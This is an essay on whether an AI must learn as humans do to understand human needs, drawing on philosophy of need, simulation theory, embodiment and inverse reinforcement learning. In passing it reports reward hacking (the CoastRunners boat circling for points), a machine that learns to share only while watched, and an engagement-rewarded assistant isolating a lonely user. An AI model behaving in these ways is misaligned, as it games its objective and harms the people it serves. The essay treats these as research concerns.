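# Must an AI Learn as Humans Do to Understand Human Needs?

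## What the question asks

Philosophy, psychology and computer science all bear on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) must learn as humans do to understand human needs. The question matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in their interest. People understand one another through a shared background that they rarely put into words. They have bodies that tire and hurt, they were all children once, and other people taught them what a closed door or a long silence means. Some argue that a machine without this background has nothing to compare people with, and so will misjudge what they need. Others answer that a machine can learn enough about people in a different way, or that language models have already acquired the background from human writing. The idea of giving a machine a childhood is nearly as old as the computer. In 1950, Alan Turing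 proposed building a "child machine" and educating it.

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "need", "understand" and "learn as humans do". Each has several meanings, so the same person can accept the claim on one reading and reject it on another. An example helps to distinguish these readings. A 74-year-old man whose wife died three weeks ago tells his home assistant, a program that answers the door and the telephone, to turn away all visitors for a month. It is much harder to tell whether this order serves him than to carry it out.

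### Needs, wants and values

A want, or preference, is what a person asks for or would choose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates an instruction from the intention behind it. The widower's instruction covers "all visitors", but he may only mean to avoid his neighbours' condolences and would be alarmed if the assistant sent away his nurse. Gabriel suggests that a machine may need a complete model of human language and interaction to recognise such intentions, including the customs and institutions that let people understand what a speaker implies.

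The assistant may correctly identify what the widower wants, yet what he wants may be bad for him. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". An adaptive preference is one that has narrowed to what a person thinks he can get. The widower may refuse company because he wrongly believes his friends visit out of duty, or because he no longer expects comfort from anyone.

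A need is something whose lack harms a person, whether or not he knows of it or asks for it. In an example from Gough (2014), *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, a diabetic needs insulin even if he has never heard of it. The best-known modern form of this idea comes from the philosopher David Wiggins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* presents it alongside rival accounts. Wiggins distinguishes instrumental needs, which serve whatever purpose someone has, from categorical needs, where avoiding harm is already part of what the word means. One can sensibly ask what Mary needs a hat for, but not what a baby needs a clean diaper for. Brian Barry had objected that every need is a need for some further end, so only the ends matter and talk of need adds nothing. Wiggins replied that avoiding harm is not a further end, because it is part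 of the idea of needing. For him, the needs with the most moral weight are those where the harm is grave, the need is hard to change, and there are few substitutes for the thing needed.

In *A theory of human need*, Doyal and Gough (1991) name two needs that all human beings have, health and autonomy. By autonomy they mean the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. They distinguish serious harm from unhappiness and define it as damage to a person's pursuit of the goals he values, which usually means losing his part in social life. In his later restatement, Gough lists eleven intermediate needs that support health and autonomy in every culture, including clean water, health care and "significant primary relationships". The things that meet a need, called its satisfiers, vary from place to place and person to person.

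The theory gives reasons both for and against following the widower's order. He needs close relationships, and he has just lost the closest. He also needs autonomy, which an assistant would harm by letting visitors in against his order. Visits are only one satisfier of his need for relationships. A telephone call with his sister every evening might do as well, in which case his order would leave no need unmet. Needs also don't always outrank wants. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who would rather have a bigger library than the exercise equipment their health requires, and thought it odd to say that anyone must give them the equipment. Critics accuse theories of need of paternalism, or deciding for other people what is good for them. Gough responds by requiring that expert knowledge be combined with the experience of the people concerned.

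Theorists disagree about how much local knowledge this takes. David Miller, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, holds that a person suffers harm when he cannot live a minimally decent life in his own society. If Miller is right, nobody can list a person's needs without knowing the norms he lives under. Doyal and Gough hold that the general list comes from science and applies everywhere, and that local knowledge is needed to determine what would satisfy those needs.

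McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, denies that people, the widower included, have a private view of their own needs. A medicine can make a man thirsty when his body needs no water, and a need can exist without any feeling at all. McLeod argues that people come to know needs, including their own, much as doctors come to know diseases, either by being told or by inference from signs that an observer sees and symptoms that the patient reports. A friend may therefore know what a man needs when the man does not. The assistant would have to find out whether the widower is eating and sleeping, whether he recovered from earlier losses by withdrawing, and whether his community mourns by gathering or by leaving the bereaved in peace. Gough counts hopelessness, indecision, a sense of futility and lack of energy as the common core of severe depression in all cultures, but three weeks after a funeral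 the same signs may be ordinary grief.

A further difficulty is that a statement about what someone needs compares two futures, only one of which will happen. This follows from the analysis that *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) offers in place of Wiggins's. On that analysis, to need something is to be in a position where life would go worse, in a particular way, without it than with it. Harm at one moment doesn't settle the comparison, because benefits at other times count too. The dentist will hurt tomorrow, but nobody needs to skip the appointment for that reason, and a visit that makes the widower weep on Tuesday may leave him steadier by spring. Risk also counts, so people need seat belts even on journeys that would have ended safely without them, and the widower may need someone to look in on him even if the month would have passed without incident.

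A value is something a person considers good or important and uses to judge choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more narrowly, as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. The widower may believe that grief is private, or that a father should not burden his children. Either belief would explain his order, and might make him stick to it long after it had begun to harm him.

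AI researchers often conflate these notions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and also found the definitions of value alignment diverse and often shallow. A designer who equates values with preferences and forgets needs will build an assistant that considers nothing about the widower beyond his order.

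### Three senses of "understand"

Understanding people, in the weakest sense, means predicting what they do. The assistant might forecast from a few years of household records that the man will ignore the telephone before noon and sleep badly on Sundays, without any notion of what a wife is. It can also predict what will become of him, and that is the kind of prediction that matters for needs.

Understanding can also mean sharing people's concepts. A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind uses to think, predict and choose. Two speakers can use the same word but group things differently. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a well-known finding about young children, who watch an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one and then insist that the tall glass holds more. Both have seen the same thing, but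 the child lacks the concept of volume, so the two will have trouble agreeing on a fair share. The same paper describes an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Such a classifier gives right answers as long as the wolves stand in snow, so its accuracy can hide the fact that it learned a concept nobody intended.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does will fit all three meanings. Rane and colleagues conclude that fluent language alone is poor proof of shared concepts.

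Researchers can instead try to look inside the system at its representations. A representation is the internal pattern, in a brain or a machine, that stands for a thing or situation. In an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connections change in training, the pattern is a long list of numbers. Researchers can check, for example, whether the pattern for "man" relates to the pattern for "king" as "woman" relates to "queen". A match is a clue that the network groups things somewhat as people do, but Rane and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee that the network uses the concept as people do.

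In the most demanding sense, understanding someone means judging new cases as that person would. On the ninth day, the widower's daughter flies in unannounced with a grandson he has never met. He left no instruction about this. The assistant has to judge whether he would think afterwards that the door should have opened, which is different from predicting that he will shout through it. Shared concepts help but are not enough, because two people may agree on what a visitor is and still disagree about which visits are intrusive. Philosophers call "intrusive" a thick term because it both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish", which criticizes an act but applies only when someone puts herself ahead of others to some degree. Some moral philosophers argue that nobody could apply such a word correctly to new cases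 from a record of past uses without seeing the point of the evaluation. If they are right, a machine could have a record of all the widower's past judgments and still misjudge whether he would want this visit.

Understanding a lonely widower in all of these senses is different from caring about him. A swindler may understand him this well without caring about him, while a two-year-old who brings him her toy bear cares about him but understands very little. An assistant whose makers rewarded it for long conversations could recognize his loneliness and be more inclined to keep him from his friends because of it. Making a machine care is a separate problem, and solving it would not remove the need for understanding, since a well-meaning assistant that misreads him can also hurt him.

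### What learning like a human involves

"Human-like learning" combines a starting point, a course of experience and a method. The starting point is whatever a learner has before it learns anything, which for people includes a body with needs of its own. Gough traces the need for supportive relationships to the large human brain, which forces an early birth and a long dependence in childhood. Experience is what happens to the learner afterwards, in its body and among other people. Rane and colleagues observe that two people can talk about apples because each has handled and tasted them and heard others speak of them, even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one. Method is the way experience changes the learner. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, holds that children first pick up words as near-empty placeholders and then fill them with meaning, largely by analogy.

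A child has all of this by definition. She is born hungry and attached to whoever feeds her. By the time she can ask why her grandfather will not open the door, she has been comforted and has wanted to be left alone herself.

A language model begins as a neural network that has no hunger and no one to be attached to. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of text. Smart and colleagues describe its basic task as predicting how an incomplete piece of text will continue. Each error leads to small changes in the network's numbers. Further training steers the model towards answers that people, or other models, rate more highly. Many of the people who wrote its training text had sat with someone in mourning, which the model has never done. Some models also learn from pictures, so they can connect the word "apple" with how an apple looks, but not with how it tastes.

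A program that learns only from its own trials doesn't even have text to learn from. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Gabriel summarises the standard account, which has four elements. The policy is the program's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the reward signal supplies the numbers it is trained to maximise. A value function estimates how much reward a situation will bring in the long run, and a model of the environment predicts what the program's actions will lead to. Gabriel recalls a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The program learned to score heavily by going round in circles without ever finishing the race. What it learned about the course was organised around points and didn't include the idea of a race, which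 would be obvious to any child playing the game.

These learners cannot be ranked on a single scale of likeness to humans. The racing program learns by trial and reward, as children partly do, but shares almost none of a child's experience. The language model has a vast record of human social life but no body. Developers also combine the types when they use reinforcement learning to refine language models. The claim that understanding requires a body therefore needs a separate argument from the claim that it requires a child's way of forming concepts. A robot brought up in a family would test only one of these claims.

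### How strong the claim is

The strongest form of the claim is that human-like learning is necessary for any understanding of human needs. A single clear counterexample would refute it, but what counts as a counterexample depends on what "understand" means. If prediction is enough, language models are already a likely counterexample, because they are trained to predict what people write and do it well. Someone who thinks understanding requires shared concepts, or judgment in new cases, can accept that models predict well and still deny that this amounts to understanding.

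A more moderate version of the claim is that human-like learning is necessary for reliable understanding. A machine without it might be right about the widower on most days but fail when his situation resembles nothing in its training, or when he asks for something other than what he needs. Isolated successes or blunders can't settle whether this version is true. Testing it requires error rates, especially in unfamiliar cases, and a fair standard of comparison. Human neighbours misjudge the bereaved too, so the machine should be held to the standard of a sensible neighbour rather than perfection.

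The weakest claim is that human-like learning only helps. It might let a machine learn about people from fewer examples, or make its mistakes easier for people to foresee, but other methods could lead to the same understanding with more difficulty. If the strongest claim is true, no number of records or books will enable the assistant to tell whether the widower needs company. If only the weakest is true, its makers can do without human-like learning and work on getting better evidence about him, perhaps starting by having the assistant ask him whether "all visitors" includes his daughter.

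## The view that we understand others by comparing them with ourselves

A neighbour who wants to know whether the widower's order covers his daughter will probably put herself in his place rather than study his past behaviour. She will imagine that her own husband has just died, that the doorbell has rung all week, and that her own child is now standing on the step. She will then guess that he wants what she would want. Her guess has some value because her make-up and upbringing are much like his. A machine with a different make-up and history could not use itself as a guide in this way. This is the main argument for thinking that only a mind with a human background can understand human needs.

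### One's own mind as a model

David Hume and Adam Smith held something like this view when they wrote about sympathy in the eighteenth century. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal gave it its modern form in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential early defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets out the basic procedure. For example, to predict what the widower will do when the telephone rings, the neighbour pretends to believe what he believes, that the caller is another acquaintance with condolences, and to want what he wants, which is not to talk. She then feeds these pretend states into the part of her mind that makes her own decisions. It works as usual but "off-line", so she reaches a decision not to answer without acting on it. Finally, she attributes that decision to him.

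Simulation theorists disagree about the last step. Goldman thinks the neighbour must look inward and classify the state that the exercise has produced in her before she can attribute it to anyone. Gordon thinks she can skip this by shifting her viewpoint until "I" refers to the widower. To find out whether he believes the caller is a bore, she then considers from his viewpoint whether the caller is a bore.

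The view is attractive because comparing others with ourselves saves effort. An engineer can predict an aeroplane's behaviour from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and watch what it does. To predict other people, we don't have to build a model, because each of us already is one. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, compares the saving to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the differences. People likewise start by assuming that others live among the same facts, threats and attractions as themselves, and make corrections only when something doesn't fit. If a woman steps sideways on a wet street, an onlooker explains it by the puddle, without thinking about her beliefs. Much of what the neighbour knows about the widower is knowledge of this kind. She knows that a house feels wrong when one of two people has gone from it, though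 she has never written that down.

### What the simulator has to be like

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation covertly relies on theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman agreed that imitating a radically different system requires a theory of it, but argued that we can imitate a similar system by running the same process in ourselves. Frank Jackson then argued that the simulator must at least know that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. Defenders answer that people have to be alike but nobody has to know it, just as salt dissolves in water whether or not anyone knows chemistry.

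Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, uses an imagined case to show how much the comparison depends on the likeness between the two people. A man can unhook his own heart, feed it pretend inputs and see what it does. To find out what climbing three flights of stairs will do to a friend's pulse, he tests his own heart and gets 120 beats a minute. This answer is right only if the two hearts are alike in the ways that matter. If he had a mechanical pump of a different design instead, he would still get an answer, with no warning that it was wrong.

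A machine that tried to simulate people would be in the same position as the man with the pump. Suppose a program, like the boat-racing one, learned only by maximizing a numerical reward. If it used its own decision-making to understand the widower, it might treat a month without visitors as a month without interruptions. It has no state that corresponds to missing someone, so it can't include that part of his situation in the simulation. The shortcut that Gordon describes would make this worse. People simulating each other don't examine the facts they assume are shared, because those facts usually are. A machine that did the same would attribute its own world to the widower by default, and would detect the mistake only when he did something unexpected. That might take a long time if he is lonely but has been given the solitude he asked for.

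This is a strong argument against machines simulating people, but a weaker one against machines understanding them, because Heal and Goldman, in answering Dennett, concede that one system can use a theory to predict a very different one, as engineers do with bridges. Showing that a mind unlike ours *cannot* understand human needs therefore requires a further premise, that no theory of people is good enough to replace simulation.

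Heal gives a reason to think the premise may be true. A theory can include the general rule that people act on their beliefs and desires. It is much harder for a theory to include what a particular set of beliefs and a particular desire will lead to, because that depends on everything else the person knows and which parts of it he treats as relevant. Nobody has managed to write down how people work this out, and Heal finds it remarkable that theorists credit small children with having learned it "at the mother's knee". She thinks a person can arrive at the specific prediction only by thinking the thoughts through, though she doesn't claim to have proved this. Her argument also concerns theories that are "humanly knowable", whereas a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers might embody a theory of people that no person could state or learn.

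Theorists often count someone as having unspoken knowledge of a theory if something inside him plays the causal role that the theory's statements would play. Heal points out that, by this standard, the man in her example who can question his own heart has a theory of hearts, and so would a man who carried a spare heart for the purpose. Similarly, a machine might contain an internal model that works as a human mind does, while the machine itself works quite differently. Its makers would then have to show that the model is faithful, which concerns the result of its learning and leaves open how it learned.

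### Evidence for theory and for simulation

On the theory view, people understand one another by applying general knowledge of how minds work, most of it unspoken. For example, someone who wants something and believes an action will get it will normally decide to take that action. Some psychologists, such as Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, think children build this knowledge as scientists do, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses. Others think much of it is inborn. If the first group is right, the neighbour herself relies on learned knowledge, and a machine could perhaps learn it too.

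Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, defends the theory view by looking at people's mistakes. When asked where an inner tube will land after leaving a spiral waterslide, many people draw a path that keeps curving. Someone who tested a scale model would also make errors, but they would scatter around the right answer. Errors that all lean one way suggest a false belief about motion. Saxe finds similarly one-sided errors in judgements about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sit before a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. The experimenter slips a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, children of about four overwhelmingly answer red. If they were simulating the adult, they should say that she doesn't know or, if they forgot to set aside their own knowledge,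 that she thinks it is green. Saxe attributes their answer to a mistaken rule in the child's theory, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Adults also make systematic mistakes. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how responsible each was for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they expected their spouse to answer. The spouses claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but each expected the other to take the credit and avoid the blame. Students who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly. The timing of children's progress is also evidence against pure simulation. Two-year-olds can allow for another person having different desires, but they need at least another year to do the same for beliefs, even though they have had beliefs of their own all along. A later paper, *The neural evidence for simulation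 is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009), describes a man who drives to his gym and finds it closed because he forgot it was a holiday. Forgetting doesn't feel like anything, so an observer has no feeling to reproduce, yet everybody understands what happened.

Simulation theorists have evidence too. People seem to imagine things using some of the same mental processes they use to perceive them. For example, some patients who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them after brain damage also leave out the left half of scenes they picture. The evidence about feelings is more direct. Huntington's disease can damage the capacity for disgust, and patients who have trouble feeling disgust also have trouble recognising it in faces, even when their eyesight and general knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still recognise it from other visual clues. A third kind of evidence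 is the "curse of knowledge", the habit of assuming that others know what we know. Saxe accepts that a simulator who forgot to set her own knowledge aside would make this mistake. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation can also account for several of the systematic errors that Saxe used as evidence against it.

Mirror neurons fire in a monkey's brain both when it grasps something and when it watches another do so. They are weaker evidence for this view than their fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their activity accompanies the understanding of an action, but that nobody has shown that disrupting the circuit reduces a monkey's understanding.

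The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different things. Saxe's best cases are about beliefs and reasoning, and she allows that mirroring may help us understand simple actions and basic emotions such as disgust and fear. Many researchers now hold hybrid accounts, some relying mainly on theory and others mainly on simulation. Heal proposes that simulation and theory suit different subjects. The neighbour can simulate the widower's reasoning from "they only come out of duty" to "I won't open the door", because the thoughts are connected in a way that makes sense. But if his sleeping pills are making him irritable, she can't discover that by imagining herself in his place. She needs to know what the pills do. Saxe suggests that if people do simulate, they first need a theory to work out which of their own beliefs to change.

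If a hybrid account is right, a machine unlike us can use only part of the human method. How much it loses depends on whether learned knowledge can cover the cases where people rely on simulation. The Huntington's patients are a small example of both outcomes, since they managed with some clues but not others.

### Background that nobody states

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the explicit facts and rules used by programs of the time could not make up for the lack of a human body and human concerns. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that people deal with the world through skills and habits that don't rest on such facts and rules. To know what a chair is, one must know how to sit, and sitting makes sense for a creature that gets tired and whose knees bend the way ours do. Chairs are also tied to tables, meals and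 manners, which vary from place to place. A programmer could add a rule for each of these, but every rule would need further rules about when it applies. People avoid this regress because their bodies and concerns already make some things stand out as relevant.

The computer scientist Peter Denning extends the argument to language models in his book *Turing's Mistake*, summarised in the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (2026). He lists common sense, dealings with other people, feelings, practical skills and culture among the things people know but cannot put into words. In his view, computers can process only what someone has encoded, so larger networks will not acquire this knowledge, because nobody can encode it. His main historical evidence is Cyc, a project that spent forty years writing down common-sense facts, reached 25 million entries and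 still fell short of common sense. He argues that culture cannot be encoded either, because every remark rests on assumptions from earlier conversations, which rested on earlier ones still. He concludes that people and machines are "aliens across an uncrossable divide".

Cyc is good evidence that people can't write their background knowledge down as a list, but much weaker evidence that a machine can't learn such knowledge from examples, because Cyc didn't learn that way. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop unspoken knowledge of their own, so human knowledge can't be beyond their reach just because it is unspoken. A machine can also learn a skill that nobody could explain to it. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and no grandmaster could have explained how to play as it does. Denning's case is stronger when he discusses what a violinist feels as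 she plays. AlphaZero could also use the final score of each game to detect its mistakes, but a machine has no comparable score for detecting that it has misread a man in mourning.

Been Kim, a researcher on making AI systems intelligible, makes a milder version of the point about culture. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she tried to explain the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment that is less than love and a little more than liking, is never romantic, and only grows with time. Kim said that to make her audience truly understand it, she would have to tell them a great deal about Korean culture. Two people from different cultures at least have families and want to survive, while a person and a machine don't share even that, so the gap between them may be wider than any between cultures. The widower may feel something like *jeong* for the man who has sold him his newspaper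 for thirty years, who would not appear on a list of his relatives and close friends.

Kim thinks ideas can cross the gap. She described how grandmasters had learned chess ideas from AlphaZero, which had learned without human games, and argued that people, and not only machines, should learn new concepts. The example of *jeong* fits her view better than Denning's, because her listeners got a rough idea of it from a few sentences, though probably not one good enough to tell whether a given friendship had it.

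### Needs of one's own

The neighbour has also gone hungry, slept badly and been left out, so she has first-hand examples of needing something. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build machines with something like needs of their own. Living things practise homeostasis, keeping internal conditions such as temperature and energy within the limits they need to survive. Damasio regards feelings as the mental expression of how well that is going. A machine that had to keep itself in working order might have a counterpart to feelings, and so a reason to prefer some outcomes to others. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a first version, a program that sorts objects into classes while those objects can help or harm its own working. They aimed to make it better at adapting when the right labels change, which is useful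 but does not directly concern other people's needs.

Later experiments brought in a second agent. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents whose energy runs down unless they eat. Only one of them, the possessor, can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. It learns to reduce a quantity called its drive, which measures how far it is from a comfortable state. When the drive depended on its own energy alone, the possessor hardly ever shared. Letting it see its partner's exact energy level made no difference. It shared when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

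*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

With this coupling but no view of the partner's state, it passed food more often than needed, as a precaution. When it could also see the partner's state, it learned to pass food when the partner was running low.

In another experiment by Yoshida and Man, the possessor had to infer its partner's state from outward signs. Each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed network computed from its energy level. The possessor could observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it learned to infer energy from expression and then applied this to its partner. Agents learned to help through this almost pure form of self-comparison. But both agents had been given the same network for producing expressions. A partner that showed hunger by a different rule would have misled the possessor.

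Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found that helping also depended on coupling in an agent with a different design. Access to the partner's state changed nothing until the partner's distress fed into the agent's own regulation, and helping vanished when Sanyal switched off the coupling or scrambled the partner's signal. In the simplest version, the agent switched from eating food to passing it only once the coupling strength reached about 0.91. When staying alive took more energy, even coupled agents did not always rescue their partners.

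These results bear more on caring than on understanding. The possessor that could see its partner's energy level knew exactly what the partner needed but let it go hungry. Coupling gave it a motive to help. The agents hardly had to find out what each other needed, because both needed the same single thing. The widower may need to sleep, to hear his sister's voice, or to stop being brought casseroles, and an assistant with a battery to protect could learn little about which of these he needs by considering its own needs.

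A more ambitious argument links vulnerability to both understanding and care. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Damasio, begin with an agent that the world can damage and that can permanently cease to exist. To last, it must keep its options open, which requires a good causal model of itself and the others around it. Because those others can widen or narrow its options, it may come to protect them, and even to treat them as part of itself. The paper proposes ways to study this but has not yet shown that it happens. The authors also acknowledge that the step to care depends on the agents needing one another. It isn't obvious that a home assistant would need the widower to flourish. If it needed him only to stay at home and keep it plugged in, its interests would conflict with his.

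### The example of sharing

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a related worry about how machines learn moral ideas. They considered controlling an AI that only answers questions by telling it which of its actions were good and which were bad, and letting it work out the general idea. Children do this well, but they share a genetic design with the people who correct them. The three argued that the concept of sharing derives partly from an inherited tendency to return favours. An AI without that tendency might form a different concept from the same lessons. A girl whose father scolds her for keeping all the biscuits will apply the lesson to toys, seats and turns on the swing. A machine might conclude that it should give up biscuits, or that it should give things up while an adult is watching, and either rule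 would fit every scolding. Formal work on inferring aims from behaviour has since made this worry more precise.

The girl in this example benefits from a starting point that makes some generalisations come more naturally than others. She isn't comparing herself with anybody, so the argument would hold even if the simulation view were false. The argument is also more tentative, since the three authors granted that learning from reward had a good record and said only that it came without a guarantee.

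Kaj Sotala also thought that an AI needs human-like concepts, but he looked for a simpler way to provide them. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes his project, funded by a $20,000 grant, to study whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do. Sotala planned to review the research on human concepts and to train deep neural networks on "moral concepts", the concepts people use to define their values. The project would also examine how far reward shapes a learner's concepts and values. Sotala had earlier suggested that the brain's way of forming concepts might be fairly simple, in which case engineers could copy it. A machine would then need a human method of learning but not a human body or childhood. This was a research plan, so it gives a reason to try the approach but no evidence yet that it works.

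### When the other person is unlike oneself

Self-comparison can go badly wrong between people too. Suppose that when the neighbour's own husband died, she filled the house with people and was glad of their company. She puts herself in the widower's place, wrongly concludes that he needs company but is too proud to say so, and sends the whole street round. In *Simulation trouble*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that simulation is not the usual way people understand each other, and he describes this kind of failure: "I understand only myself in that other's situation".

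Simulation theorists treat such mistakes as evidence for their view. Setting one's own feelings aside takes effort, so if people simulate, they should often project those feelings onto others, which is what happens. This supports simulation as an account of how people form their judgements. But the argument about machines requires simulation to be a *reliable* way to learn what others need, and the same mistakes count against that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the theory is about how we arrive at judgements of other minds, and leaves aside whether those judgements amount to knowledge.

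Gordon's own account suggests where the method can be trusted. For most of history, he argues, people dealt mainly with small groups whose members agreed about what was dangerous, attractive or important. The assumption of a shared world worked well in those groups and needed only small corrections, but it needs extensive ones with people from distant cultures. Each correction requires information about the other person that the simulator can't get from herself. Someone has to tell the neighbour that in the widower's family the bereaved keep to themselves for forty days, or that he went off alone when his brother died and it helped him, and they could tell an assistant just as easily.

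The neighbour still has fewer mistakes to correct. Even if she mourns differently, she doesn't have to learn that grief is tiring, that it comes in waves, or that a man may snap at someone he is glad to see. Her mistakes are likely to be about the ways his life differs from hers, and she can often discover those differences by asking. A machine that began without this common ground would have to learn what she and the man have in common as well as how they differ, and it might not know which questions to ask.

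## The argument that behaviour alone does not reveal what people need

A machine that can't use itself as a model of the widower could watch him instead. It could record when he gets up, which calls he lets ring and whose letters he keeps, and infer what he wants. Computer scientists have studied this method for more than 25 years, and have proved that even a complete record of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify his aims unless the observer also makes assumptions. The method attracted them partly because it seemed to require no shared background, but this result suggests that it does.

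### Working back from actions to aims

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. The reward function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that watches someone every morning and infers that he wants coffee. The paper adds that the robot should then help him get coffee, not seek coffee for itself.

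A program of this kind tries out many reward functions, works out how a person with each one would behave, and favours those that match what it has seen. It therefore has to assume something about how people get from wants to actions. A common assumption is that they choose well apart from random slips:

*P*(action) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action)

The value of an action includes whatever reward it leads to later. If *β* is zero, the person chooses at random. As *β* grows, he becomes more likely to take the best action.

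The method can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the method's largest published use, on 110 million trips from Google Maps. The program learned from travellers' routes how they weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without ever having felt tired on a hill itself. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

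Even a person who never makes a mistake leaves his reward function partly open. Suppose someone's true reward function is *r*. An observer can choose any number *h* for each situation and build a rival:

*r*′ = *r* + *γ* × *h*(next situation) − *h*(present situation)

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that sets how much weight the person gives the future. (If chance affects what happens next, the formula uses the average of *h* over the possible next situations.) The rival function adds reward when the person arrives somewhere and subtracts the same amount when he leaves. These changes cancel out along any path, so the same behaviour is best under both functions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no estimation method can tell the two functions apart, because both generate exactly the same data.

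The difference matters when circumstances change. A program might infer that the widower enjoys his walk to the newspaper kiosk when he only wants the paper, and the mistake would not show until the kiosk began to deliver. But further observation can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines his rewards, apart from a constant that does not affect his choices.

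### Any aim fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that behaviour is ambiguous in a way that more observation may not resolve. The ambiguity arises because people make systematic mistakes. For example, if someone always underestimates how long a job will take, a program that assumes mistakes are random will infer that he likes being late.

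They therefore describe a person by two unknowns. One is his reward function, *R*. The other is his planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all his good sense, biases and blind spots. Together they produce his policy, *π*, the full list of what he would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. Such an observer could predict everything the widower does and would learn nothing more by watching him. To work out what he wants, the observer would still have to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. An observer who may assume any kind of irrationality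 can therefore attribute any wants to the widower.

A machine also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, which is the difference between the reward a course of action yields and the most that any course could have yielded. If a machine knows nothing about the reward function, then for any course of action it takes, there is a possible reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

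Most of these ways of splitting the policy are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless to the observer, and a fourth that reverses the truth. The table shows all four pairs applied to the widower.

| Planner and reward function | What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | He follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Nothing can help or harm him |
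| Greedy planner, reward for his actual behaviour | To do exactly what he does at each moment | He always takes the most rewarding action | He never makes mistakes, even when he burns the toast |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for his actual behaviour | To do anything except what he does | He always takes the least rewarding action | It should stop him from doing whatever he is doing |
| True planner and true reward function, both reversed | The opposite of what he really wants | He plans as he really does, but against his wants | It should work against his real wants |

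The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. If the reward function gives 1 to whatever the widower does and 0 to everything else, this planner reproduces his behaviour exactly. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Given the same reward function with its sign reversed, it also reproduces his behaviour, because his actions now score lowest.

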